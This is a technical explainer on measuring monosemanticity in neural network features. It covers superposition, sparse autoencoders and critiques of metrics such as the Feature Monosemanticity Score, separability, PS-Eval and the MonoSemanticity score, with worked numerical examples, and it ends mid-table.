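# Measuring and guiding monosemanticity in neural network features

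## What it means for a feature to be monosemantic

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, one list per layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, with one value per input or per token (a word or piece of a word). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does from internal parts like these. This would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one concept, meaning a property of inputs that a person could name, such as "toxic text" or "parrot". Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it stands for one concept and polysemantic if it stands for several unrelated ones.

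In large language models, monosemantic neurons seem to be rare, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed. Much work since then has gone into finding better units. The word "feature" covers both the old units and the new: a feature is any unit that someone is considering as the carrier of a concept. (Many papers also use "feature" for the concept itself, which makes them harder to read than they need to be.)

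### A polysemantic neuron

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

If this neuron is strongly active on a token, an observer can conclude that one of four things is probably going on, but has to read the text to find out which. Switching the neuron off also gives an ambiguous result, because a change in the output could come from its role in any of the four.

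Inspection can also fail without anyone noticing. People usually interpret a neuron by reading the few inputs that activate it most, but Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic on such a list because their other meanings only appear at lower activations. This method can also miss concepts that the layer represents. When Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples, they found only one, and it had just one Arabic example. The layer does carry information about Arabic script, but it is spread over many neurons.

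### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has a direction, which is a particular mix of neuron values. The layer's state is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A layer of $n$ neurons can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores more than $n$ concepts, some directions overlap, so reading one concept also picks up a bit of another. This interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

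Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the smallest possible case, in which one neuron stores two concepts by writing +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each concept independently appears on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. A neuron that stores one concept perfectly and ignores the other has an error of $p$. Sharing the neuron therefore gives fifty times less error at $p = 0.01$ (0.0002 against 0.01), but more error when $p$ is above one half.

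Trained networks learn such arrangements without being designed to, at least in toy settings. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general regime as one with far fewer active concepts than neurons and far fewer neurons than concepts. There are then too few neurons for each concept to have its own, so polysemantic neurons are unavoidable.

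Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts each have their own neuron, rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues use this case to distinguish superposition, which concerns the directions, from polysemanticity, which depends on the choice of axes.

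### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, the obvious approach is to look for those directions, and the standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train this small network to reconstruct another network's activations using a few active units from a large set. Each unit in the SAE's hidden layer is called a latent.

In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into latent activations:

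$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which the latent adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the length of $x$. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256, which gave 512 to 131,072 latents.

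With more latents than neurons, there are endlessly many ways to write $x$ as a sum of decoder directions. Sparsity is what narrows the choice. The training loss adds a penalty on total latent activity to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces the penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids a known side effect of the penalty, which shrinks every positive activation towards zero.

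Two neurons and three latents are enough to do the arithmetic by hand (expansion factor 1.5). Let the decoder directions sit at 120 degrees to each other:

| Latent | Concept | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arabic script | (1, 0) |
| 2 | DNA sequences | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 3 | base64 (binary data written as letters and digits) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions, with all offsets at zero. A text with DNA at strength 2 gives the activation vector (−1, 1.73). The first neuron's activation is −1, and it would also be −1 for base64 at strength 2, so the neuron on its own is polysemantic. The encoder takes the dot product of the vector with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original vector up to rounding.

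With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.2, all from the penalty. Lowering the activation to 1.95 would add 0.0025 of error but reduce the penalty by 0.005, so training shrinks the activation slightly below the true strength. TopK with $K = 1$ would keep the full activation of 2.

When Arabic script and DNA are both present at strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73), the latents are 1, 1 and 0, and the squared reconstruction error is 1. The latents detect both concepts, but at half strength. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish the input from an empty one.

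For their real model, Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. They found separate latents for Arabic script, DNA and Hebrew, and a blinded annotator rated the latents far more interpretable than the neurons. However, it is too early to dismiss neurons entirely. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that apply an activation function to each neuron separately) are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

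### Purity, concentration and effect

Whether a feature is monosemantic depends on which of three properties the word refers to. Purity is the degree to which a feature responds to one concept and nothing else. Concentration is the degree to which one feature alone carries the concept. Effect is whether intervening on the feature changes only one thing.

Published definitions of monosemanticity differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al.) defines it as the similarity of the inputs that strongly activate a neuron, which is a matter of purity. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich et al., 2025) introduces the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which starts from labelled concepts and also requires concentration, meaning that no other feature represents the concept comparably well.

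Eastwood and Williams distinguished purity from concentration in 2018, before SAEs, for learned representations in general. They called purity "disentanglement" and concentration "completeness", as *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) explains. Other authors call them "modularity" and "compactness".

A small table of activations shows how purity and concentration come apart:

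| Input contains | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A only | 4 | 3 |
| Concept B only | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 is perfectly pure because only concept A activates it. But A is not concentrated, because feature 2 also represents a good part of it. Feature 2 is therefore not pure, even though concept B is perfectly concentrated in it.

The table has to include that one mixed feature. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) points out that if there are exactly as many features as concepts, and the features represent all the concepts, then perfect purity everywhere implies perfect concentration everywhere. This doesn't hold when there are spare features, and SAEs have thousands of them. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in an SAE with 512 latents, but three in an SAE with 4,096: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one that seems to respond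 to base64 strings encoding ordinary text. All three can be pure with respect to base64 even though none of them represents it alone.

Their Arabic-script latent illustrates the two properties on real data. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% at activations above 5, so purity depends heavily on the threshold for counting the latent as active. Concentration is weaker. The latent does not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent fires on exactly those instances.

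*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) argues that concentration shouldn't be part of the definition, partly because forcing each concept into one dimension can make the representation less useful. *Measuring Disentanglement* also ranks purity above concentration in practice. This seems right for reading a single latent: if a pure latent fires, its concept is present, whatever the other latents are doing. Concentration matters more for detecting every instance of a concept, or removing it, since a pure latent can miss many instances of the concept it is named after.

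Effect does not follow from the other two. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that some definitions of disentanglement include it by requiring that a change in one dimension affect only one factor. In the three-latent SAE, every latent is pure and every concept sits in one latent when inputs contain a single concept, but steering still affects two concepts. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a decoder direction to its activations. With Arabic script at strength 2, the latents are 2, 0 and 0. Adding the DNA direction at strength 2 changes them to 1, 1 and 0. DNA rises by half the intended amount and Arabic script falls by half, because the two directions overlap.

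The effect of this on the output depends on how later layers use the vector, which only an experiment can settle. Shi and colleagues therefore treat recovering a direction and showing its causal role as claims that need separate evidence. Bricken and colleagues supplied some evidence of a causal role for the Arabic latent. Setting the latent to zero in an Arabic passage made the model worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting the full stop. Holding it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers also had an effect in line with the Arabic interpretation. This is good evidence of a mostly clean effect, but it covers only one latent, which the researchers picked because it was easy to analyse.

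### What the training loss leaves open

An SAE's loss depends only on the activation vector, its reconstruction and the latent activations. It doesn't measure whether the latents match concepts, so an SAE can have low reconstruction error and few active latents without having found the right features.

The sparsity penalty sometimes favors purer features. Suppose the two features in the table above have perpendicular decoder directions of length 1. An input with concept A activates them at 4 and 3, for a total of 7. A latent pointing along A's direction would reconstruct A equally well on its own with an activation of 5, so the purer features give a lower loss in this case.

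In other cases the sparsity penalty favors the wrong solution. Let A and B have perpendicular directions, and let A alone, B alone and both together be equally common. With one latent per concept, the penalties for the three kinds of input are 1, 1 and 2. Now add a latent that fires only when both concepts are present and points along the diagonal, while the other two latents are inactive on those inputs. A ReLU encoder can do this exactly. The penalties become 1, 1 and 1.41, reconstruction is still perfect, and no input activates more than one latent. The loss is lower and the SAE is sparser, but each concept is now represented by two latents instead of one.

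Sparse activity does not guarantee monosemanticity either. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one concept only, the prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though at most one neuron can be active. This argument concerns networks trained to predict tokens. SAEs minimise squared error instead, and Bricken and colleagues think the problem need not arise in that case, so the argument counts against sparsity in general more than against SAEs.

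Comparisons between trained SAEs support the same conclusion. Pach and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the input from several nested subsets of their latents as well as from the full set. These generally had higher monosemanticity scores in the paper than ordinary SAEs of the same size, but explained two or three percentage points less of the variance in the activations, so selecting the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would generally have meant selecting the less monosemantic one.

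The loss contains no information about a latent's effect on the network's output, because this kind of SAE training never runs the rest of the network. That effect can therefore serve as an independent check.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and its data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on inspecting latents by hand, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy networks with known concepts.

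## Scores computed from labelled concepts

There is no list of the concepts an SAE should find, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues resorted to inspecting latents by hand. Labelled data avoids this problem. If people have marked which texts are toxic, researchers can easily check whether any latent is active on those texts and no others. But a score based on this check covers only the concepts someone thought to label and the kinds of text in the dataset.

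### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

To compute the FMS, Härle and colleagues use two sets of texts, one with a given concept and one without. The SAE converts the texts into latent activations, and a decision tree learns to predict from them whether a text contains the concept. A decision tree is a classifier made of threshold questions, such as "is latent 512 above 0.3?", where each answer determines the next question. The single latent used in the question at the top of the tree, called the root, is the candidate for the concept.

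The score has three ingredients:

1. Capacity, written $\text{accs}_0$, is the accuracy of the root question on its own.
2. The local score measures how much accuracy falls without the root latent. Remove that latent, train a new tree on the others, and call the accuracy of the new root $\text{accs}_1$. The local score is $2(\text{accs}_0 - \text{accs}_1)$. Guessing is right half the time if the two sets are equally large, so the factor of 2 stretches the result to a scale from 0 to 1.
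3. The global score measures how much the other latents add. Train deeper and deeper trees, and call their accuracies $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n$, stopping when accuracy is close to 1. The global score is $1 - A(n)/n$, where $A(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - \text{accs}_0)$. In other words, it is one minus the average gain over the root alone.

The FMS multiplies capacity by the mean of the other two:

$$\text{FMS@1} = \text{accs}_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

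The local score is calculated by removing one latent in FMS@1 and the top five in FMS@5. If there are several concepts, the final score is the average of their scores.

Härle and colleagues illustrate the formula with a publicly released SAE for the language model Llama 3 8B. Its capacity is 0.75, its local score 0.10 and its global score 0.79. This means that the best latent classifies 75% of the texts correctly, the second-best classifies 70%, and combining latents helps a good deal. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.89 / 2 = 0.33, but they report 0.34, probably because the reported score is an average over three datasets. The same SAE scores 0.37 on Shakespearean style, 0.42 on toxicity and 0.24 on personal data (an average over 24 labels such as names and phone numbers), and the mean of these is 0.34. The capacity, local and global scores in the example also match their averages over the three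 datasets, and a product of averages generally differs from an average of products.

An ordinary SAE that Härle and colleagues trained themselves did worse, scoring 0.26 on toxicity and 0.28 on each of the other two, while an SAE trained with concept labels averaged 0.52. The ordinary SAE's local scores were 0.00, 0.02 and 0.03, so removing the best latent made almost no difference. In an example from Härle and colleagues, either this SAE's latents for usernames and email addresses both respond to the username "20jey.malov" or neither does. For usernames, this SAE has a capacity of 0.69, a local score of 0.04 and a global score of 0.71, which gives an FMS of 0.26.

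### How the tree chooses and combines latents

The tree does not choose its root by accuracy. It chooses the question that leaves the lowest Gini impurity, which for a group of texts with a share $p$ of toxic ones is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0 if the group is all of one kind and 0.5 if it is evenly mixed. Suppose there are 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts, and only two latents carry any information:

| Latent | Active on toxic texts | Active on harmless texts | Accuracy | Average impurity after the split |
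|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 0.750 | 0.37 |
| B | 45 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.35 |

The tree picks B, which is purer but less accurate. Härle and colleagues describe capacity as the best separation a single feature can achieve, but in this example it isn't. Removing B raises the accuracy to 0.75, which makes the local score −0.05. The example code Härle and colleagues published sets negative local scores to zero, so the final score doesn't show the problem.

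The paper describes the $n$ steps of the global score as adding features one at a time, but each step in the code adds one level of depth to the tree. A tree of depth $d$ can contain up to $2^d - 1$ questions, and each can use a different latent, so $n$ is not the number of latents that the concept needs. Five levels allow up to 31 latents, and ten allow up to 1,023. A tree may use fewer because it can use the same latent more than once and some branches end early.

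The ordinary SAE needed an average of 41 tree nodes to match the accuracy that the SAE trained with labels reached with one latent. For IP addresses, usernames and phone numbers, it needed over 750. A tree with 41 nodes has at least six levels, and one with 750 has at least ten.

Averaging over depths hides much of this difference. If accuracy rises in a straight line from $\text{accs}_0$ to 1, the average gain is half the total rise, however many levels it takes. A concept with a capacity of 0.75 therefore gets a global score of 0.875 whether the tree needs two levels or twenty, although the deeper tree could use hundreds of times as many latents. Node counts are a better measure of how widely a concept is spread than the global score.

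Härle and colleagues note that other classifiers could replace the tree, and outline a version with linear support vector machines, which classify by a weighted sum of latents. They call the results directly comparable, but this seems doubtful for the local score. In the tree version, $\text{accs}_1$ is the accuracy of the next-best single latent, whereas in the linear version, as they describe it, $\text{accs}_1$ is the accuracy of a classifier that uses all the remaining latents together. With thousands of latents left, that classifier would usually beat any single one, so the local score would be zero or negative for almost every SAE.

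### What range of scores is possible

The FMS nominally runs from 0 to 1, but its formula restricts it to a much narrower range. The limits below are calculated from the formula rather than taken from the paper, and they assume equal numbers of texts with and without the concept.

Accuracy after removal cannot fall below 0.5 (apart from noise), so the local score is at most $2\,\text{accs}_0 - 1$. The global score is at most 1. Putting both into the formula gives a ceiling of

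$$\text{accs}_0 \times \frac{(2\,\text{accs}_0 - 1) + 1}{2} = \text{accs}_0^2$$

The FMS also has a minimum. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the average gain is at most $1 - \text{accs}_0$ and the global score is at least $\text{accs}_0$. Even with a local score of zero, the FMS is therefore at least $\text{accs}_0^2/2$, so capacity determines the score to within a factor of two. At a capacity of 0.75, the FMS can range from 0.28 to 0.56, and the released SAE's 0.34 is near the bottom of that range.

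Some invented cases make the scale easier to read:

| Case | Capacity | Accuracy after removal | Global score | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect latent, nothing elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two perfect, identical latents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Three pure latents, each covering a third of the concept | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| No information about the concept in any latent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
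| Many weak latents, with an average gain of 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

The fourth row shows a problem with the score. Latents with no information get 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25, because deeper trees do no better, which makes the global score perfect. The last row shows a worse problem, because an SAE that represents the concept but spreads it over many latents can score below an SAE that doesn't represent it.

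The released SAE's published FMS of 0.24 on personal data is below the score for useless latents, even though its best single latents are right 64% of the time on average. The ordinary SAE's 0.28 equals the score for three pure latents that divide the concept neatly between them. Readers cannot tell from an FMS of 0.28 alone whether the concept is divided this way, so reports should always include the score's three ingredients.

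Much of the trouble comes from taking the arithmetic mean of the local and global scores. Härle and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean, which is close to zero whenever either score is. It lowers the ordinary SAE's average from 0.27 to 0.03, and would give useless latents exactly 0. They preferred the arithmetic mean because the harmonic mean is unstable near zero, and because they regard the two scores as complementary, so a good result on one should count even if the other is poor. These reasons are sound, but the score should at least come with a warning that a latent carrying no information gets 0.25.

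Unequal classes shift the scale further. If 90% of the texts lacked the concept, always guessing "absent" would be right 90% of the time. Useless latents would score 0.9 × 1 / 2 = 0.45, and a perfect latent would score only (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.60. FMS values are therefore comparable only between datasets with the same class balance.

### What a high FMS shows

The FMS mainly measures concentration. It measures purity only through capacity, because a latent that is active on texts without the concept misclassifies them. This check covers only the texts in the dataset. A latent that is active on both toxic English and Korean recipes can get a perfect score if the dataset contains no Korean. Similarly, the polysemantic neuron from the previous section, which responds to English dialogue among other things, could look like a dialogue detector in a dataset of dialogue and news.

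Balanced classes also make impurity look smaller than it is for rare concepts. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' training tokens. A latent that was active on every Arabic token and on 5% of all others would have 97.5% accuracy on a balanced test, which allows an FMS of up to 0.95. In ordinary text, only about one in forty of the tokens that activate it would be Arabic.

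Duplicates have the opposite effect. If an SAE has two identical, perfectly pure latents, the score is 0.50, which is also the highest score a single latent with about 71% accuracy can get. The penalty makes sense if the goal is to remove the concept by switching off one latent, because the copy would still be there, but not if the goal is only to read the latent.

Other latents can also lower the score without representing the concept. In the SAE trained with labels, the second-best latent for toxicity was active only on swear words, and the third-best latent for Shakespearean style was active on words like "shall". Both seem to be good monosemantic latents for narrower concepts. But a latent for "shall" is enough to identify much of Shakespeare, so accuracy stays high after the main Shakespeare latent is removed, which lowers the score. The size of this effect depends on the comparison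 texts. Here they are modern versions of the same lines, in which "shall" is presumably rare. If the comparison were with the King James Bible, the same latent would separate the two texts much less well, and the local score would probably rise without any change to the SAE.

### Sparse probing and the Mutual Information Gap

Two older measures overlap with parts of the FMS. One is $k$-sparse probing, in which a linear classifier predicts the concept from only $k$ latents. With $k = 1$, this is nearly the same as capacity. Raising $k$ gives a curve like the one used for the global score, but plotted against the number of latents instead of the levels of a tree. If accuracy is still rising at $k = 50$, the concept is not concentrated in a handful of latents.

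The FMS was meant to fill a gap in $k$-sparse probing, which has no equivalent of the local score. Two duplicate features that each predict the concept perfectly give an accuracy of 1 at $k = 1$ and at every larger $k$, so the accuracy does not show that there is a second copy.

Härle and colleagues also ran the $k = 1$ test from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs that supplies its own concepts. The ordinary SAEs scored between 0.74 and 0.77, and the ones trained with labels all scored about 0.75. Training with labels had nearly doubled the average FMS but did not raise these scores, so the improvement seems confined to the labelled concepts. A single FMS value therefore applies to one concept in an SAE and is little guide to the quality of the SAE as a whole.

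The Mutual Information Gap comes from research on disentanglement, and Härle and colleagues describe their local and global scores as closely related to it. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing a latent's activation reduces uncertainty about the concept. The gap is the highest mutual information across all latents minus the second-highest, divided by the initial uncertainty about the concept (1 bit for balanced classes).

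For latents A and B in the example above, counting only whether each is active, the mutual information with toxicity is 0.19 bits for A and 0.27 bits for B. The gap is 0.08 bits, so neither latent clearly stands out as the one that carries toxicity. Mutual information and the Gini criterion both rank B above A, while accuracy ranks A higher.

The gap is zero for latents with no information, which is more sensible than 0.25. But it is also zero for two perfect duplicates, so a gap of zero could mean that the SAE represents the concept twice or not at all. Reporting the highest value along with the gap would fix this, just as reporting capacity along with the FMS fixes most of the FMS's problems.

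### Separating distributions of activations

Each measure so far involves finding the best latent for a given concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead score every neuron or latent in a layer and take the average. Their datasets divide texts or words into classes, such as the four topics of AG News (world, sports, business and science).

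They first took the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation for each class and counted how many were common to all classes. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among the neurons of the language model Gemma 2 2B and about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents. But a latent that is active for two classes can still reveal the class if it is weakly active for one and strongly active for the other. Counting overlaps misses this, so they then compared whole distributions of activations.

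Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a latent's activations on class $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ stand for entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The separability of the latent is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The numerator is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if the latent has the same activation distribution on every class and $\log_2 k$ if the distributions do not overlap. For equally common classes it equals the mutual information between activation and class, so latents A and B have divergences of 0.19 and 0.27. The square root turns these into separabilities of 0.44 and 0.52, so modest amounts of information give fairly high scores.

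Fereidouni and colleagues computed the average for Gemma 2 2B and four SAEs of two sizes. The number of active latents is the average per input:

| | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the model | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 latents, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16,000 latents, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
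| 65,000 latents, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| 65,000 latents, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE scores higher than the neurons on every dataset. On a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the neurons score between 0.29 and 0.44 and the SAE between 0.60 and 0.72. When two SAEs are the same size, the sparser one always scores higher, and Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that sparsity plays a critical role in separating concepts.

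They also credit larger SAEs with better separation. In the main text, they compare a 16,000-latent SAE with 116 active latents to a 65,000-latent SAE with 93, so the larger SAE is also sparser. The smaller one beats the 65,000-latent SAE with 197 active latents on three of five datasets. Size probably does help, since the larger SAE with 197 active latents beats the smaller one with 285 on every dataset, but that comparison also favours the sparser SAE.

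Separability may not be the same as monosemanticity. Suppose a latent activates at about 10 on world news, 20 on sports, 30 on business and 40 on science, and these distributions don't overlap. It gets a perfect score of 1, although it responds to all four topics. Fereidouni and colleagues accept that a neuron that activates for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if the distributions are clearly distinct. This latent would not count as monosemantic under the definition of purity used here, and switching it off would disturb all four topics.

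The formula alone can give a low score to an ideal latent, such as one that always activates at the same level on sports articles and never on others. If inactivity counts as an activation of zero, this latent scores 0.64 with four equally common classes and 0.31 with 14, because its activations don't distinguish the other classes from each other. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this by setting a latent's separability to 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept.

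The rule creates a new problem for rarely active latents. A latent that fires only once in the dataset satisfies it automatically. If there are four equally common topics, a latent that fires on two random articles satisfies it a quarter of the time. Sparser SAEs have fewer activations, so they may well contain more latents of this kind, and the rule could account for some of the benefit of sparsity in the table. Recomputing the averages without latents that fire on only a few inputs would test this.

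The erasure experiments in the same paper give another reason for caution about sparsity. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the models lose one concept while keeping the others, and measured success as the drop in accuracy on the target minus the average drop on the rest. Success, averaged over four methods that weaken activations selectively, correlates with separability at 0.77, but this figure pools the SAEs with the neurons of the original models, which score low on both measures. In ten comparisons between SAEs of the same size, the sparser SAE always had higher separability, yet their own erasure method was more selective on the less sparse one in seven. The correlation is therefore good evidence that SAEs allow cleaner erasure than neurons, but not that separability can be used to choose the better of two SAEs.

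### Separating the senses of a word

A more demanding test holds the word constant and varies only its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval for this purpose. It contains 1,112 pairs of sentences from the existing Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, and its meaning is the same in exactly half of the pairs. In one pair with different meanings, "space" appears in a sentence about astronauts and in another about somebody's teeth.

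For each sentence, the test finds the most active latent at the target word. A good SAE should have the same top latent when the meanings match and a different one when they differ. Treating "same latent" as a prediction of "same meaning" gives four counts:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Different top latents | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

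From these counts, Minegishi and colleagues compute the usual measures. Accuracy is (TP + TN) / 1,112. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), precision is TP / (TP + FP), and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. Specificity, TN / (TN + FP), is the share of pairs with different meanings that get different latents. It is a poor measure on its own, because an SAE whose top latent was random would almost never give both members of a pair the same latent, so its specificity would be close to 1.

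An SAE's F1 score is evidence of sensitivity to meaning only if it exceeds 0.67. A top latent that detects the word "space" regardless of its meaning would already reach that score, because every pair would get the same latent, giving a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5, and an F1 of 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67.

Measured against this baseline, the results for three publicly released SAEs are not encouraging:

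| SAE for | Same top latent when meaning is the same | Same top latent when meaning differs | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.60 |

For GPT-2 small, the top latent depends somewhat on meaning, but it stays the same in most of the pairs where it should change. For the other two models, meaning makes almost no difference to the top latent.

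Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. On the model's fourth layer, accuracy rose from 0.60 at an expansion factor of 8 to 0.67 at 64, then fell to 0.66 at 128. They interpret this as the benefit of size levelling off. On the sixth layer, accuracy was still rising at 128, so the best size may depend on the layer.

Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with plain ReLU scored higher than SAEs with TopK or JumpReLU. On the fourth layer, the ReLU version had an F1 score of 0.76, while TopK versions scored between 0.62 and 0.66. JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, scored 0.66 to 0.67. ReLU also scored highest on the sixth layer. Researchers introduced TopK and JumpReLU because they reconstruct activations better at a given level of sparsity, so Minegishi and colleagues argue that improving this trade-off need not make latents more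 monosemantic. Neither alternative clearly does better than the baseline, a latent that ignores meaning altogether. One JumpReLU version had a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50, almost exactly what such a latent would have.

Greater sparsity also affects PS-Eval results and the separability score differently. When $K$ fell from 384 to 96 in the TopK SAEs on the fourth layer, recall rose from 0.62 to 0.88 while precision fell from 0.69 to 0.53. The top latent became more stable, even across different meanings. A plausible explanation is that when an SAE has few active latents, the strongest one represents the identity of the word. The F1 score hardly changed, so greater sparsity brought no overall gain in this test.

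Minegishi and colleagues also report that specificity rises in deeper layers, from about the sixth onwards, and is higher for the output of attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens) than for the other parts they tested. They infer that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish the senses of a word. This is plausible, since a model has to use context to distinguish them, but the evidence for attention is weak. The attention SAE also had a lower F1 score, and high specificity with low F1 would also appear if the top latent changed more often for every pair, including pairs with the same meaning.

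PS-Eval's results depend heavily on its looking only at the most active latent. If an SAE had a strong latent for the word "space" and two weaker ones for its senses, PS-Eval would record a failure even though the SAE separated the senses cleanly. It can also record a success when the top latent has no apparent connection to the word's meaning. Minegishi and colleagues checked which output tokens the top latents' decoder directions promote. For "space", the tokens fit the meanings well, with "flight" and "gravity" for outer space and "Layout" and "vacated" for a gap. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, however, the top tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which look like the ends of "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". The pair counts as correct because this latent differs from the one for a ball in a game, but nothing suggests that it is related to dancing. Minegishi and colleagues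 acknowledge that the most active latent may not reflect the word's meaning, and they suggest that future versions compare the full set of latent activations.

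## Scores computed from the similarity of activating inputs

Every score so far depends on labels. If nobody has labelled parrots, the FMS cannot detect that an SAE has a good parrot latent. An alternative that works without labels is to measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to each other. Images that activate a parrot latent, for example, should resemble each other whether or not anyone has labelled them. The choice of similarity measure has a large effect on the scores.

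### The MonoSemanticity score

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) of Pach and colleagues applies this idea to images. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Pass a large set of images through a separate image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector called an embedding. Pach and colleagues mostly use the encoder DINOv2.
2. For each pair of images $n$ and $m$, compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of their embeddings. This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
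3. Record the feature's activation on every image and rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled activation $\tilde{a}_n$.
4. Average the similarities, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations.

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Suppose there are four images: two parrots, a phone and a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has 0.1.

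| Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Phone | Ruler | MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Equal activation on all four | | | | 0.23 |

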